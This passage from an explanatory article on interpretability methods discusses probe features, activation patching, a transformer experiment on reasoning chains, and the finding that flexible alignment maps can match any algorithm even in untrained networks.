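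The difference was smaller when the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The study also mostly covers one layer of one model. It shows that the features with the largest weight in a probe need not be the ones that most affect the model's answers. It doesn't show that the model makes no use of what the probe reads, since removing the probe's whole direction from the hidden states flipped 18.1% of the answers.

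### From an effect to a derivation

Hu and colleagues ask whether a network uses some information, what role the relevant component plays, and how the components work together. Even in a well-controlled experiment, a changed answer does not settle the last two questions. In the Erin example, experimenters would also have to show that the changed state records that Erin is rough, and that the network combines this information with rule 2 to reach "white".

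Hong and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on problems with two chains, one of which contains "and" or "or". In its second layer, they found a signal that indicates which chain the question is about. When they subtracted the signal for the simple chain, the network consistently gave the right first word for the other chain. When they added it to problems about the other chain, the attention in the third layer shifted as expected, but more than 90% of the time the network failed to give the right word for the simple chain. The signal seems to switch between two ways of answering without supplying the answer itself, although the subtraction alone might have suggested that it contains the answer.

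Patching whole states can't isolate an intermediate conclusion if it shares a hidden state with other information. Researchers sometimes deal with this by learning which part of the state to swap. They choose an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that turns a hidden state into new coordinates, and assign some of these to a step of a proposed algorithm, for example whether Erin is rough. They replace only those coordinates with the donor's and convert the result back:

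$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{donor}})_{\text{rough}},\ \phi(h_{\text{receiving}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

If the network's answers after such swaps match what the algorithm would give, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network to any algorithm if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. In one experiment, they used a proposed algorithm for finding the indirect object of a sentence. With a flexible enough map, the swaps matched the algorithm 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

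The proof no longer works if $\phi$ has to be linear, but networks may store some information in non-linear ways that a linear map could miss. The dilemma for Sutter and colleagues is that they see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Probing has the same difficulty, because a strong enough map or probe can compute part of the result itself. The patching experiments described above swapped activations directly, without a learned map, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Anyone who uses a learned map to look for "Erin is rough" should also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, because success there would mean that the map itself was computing the result.
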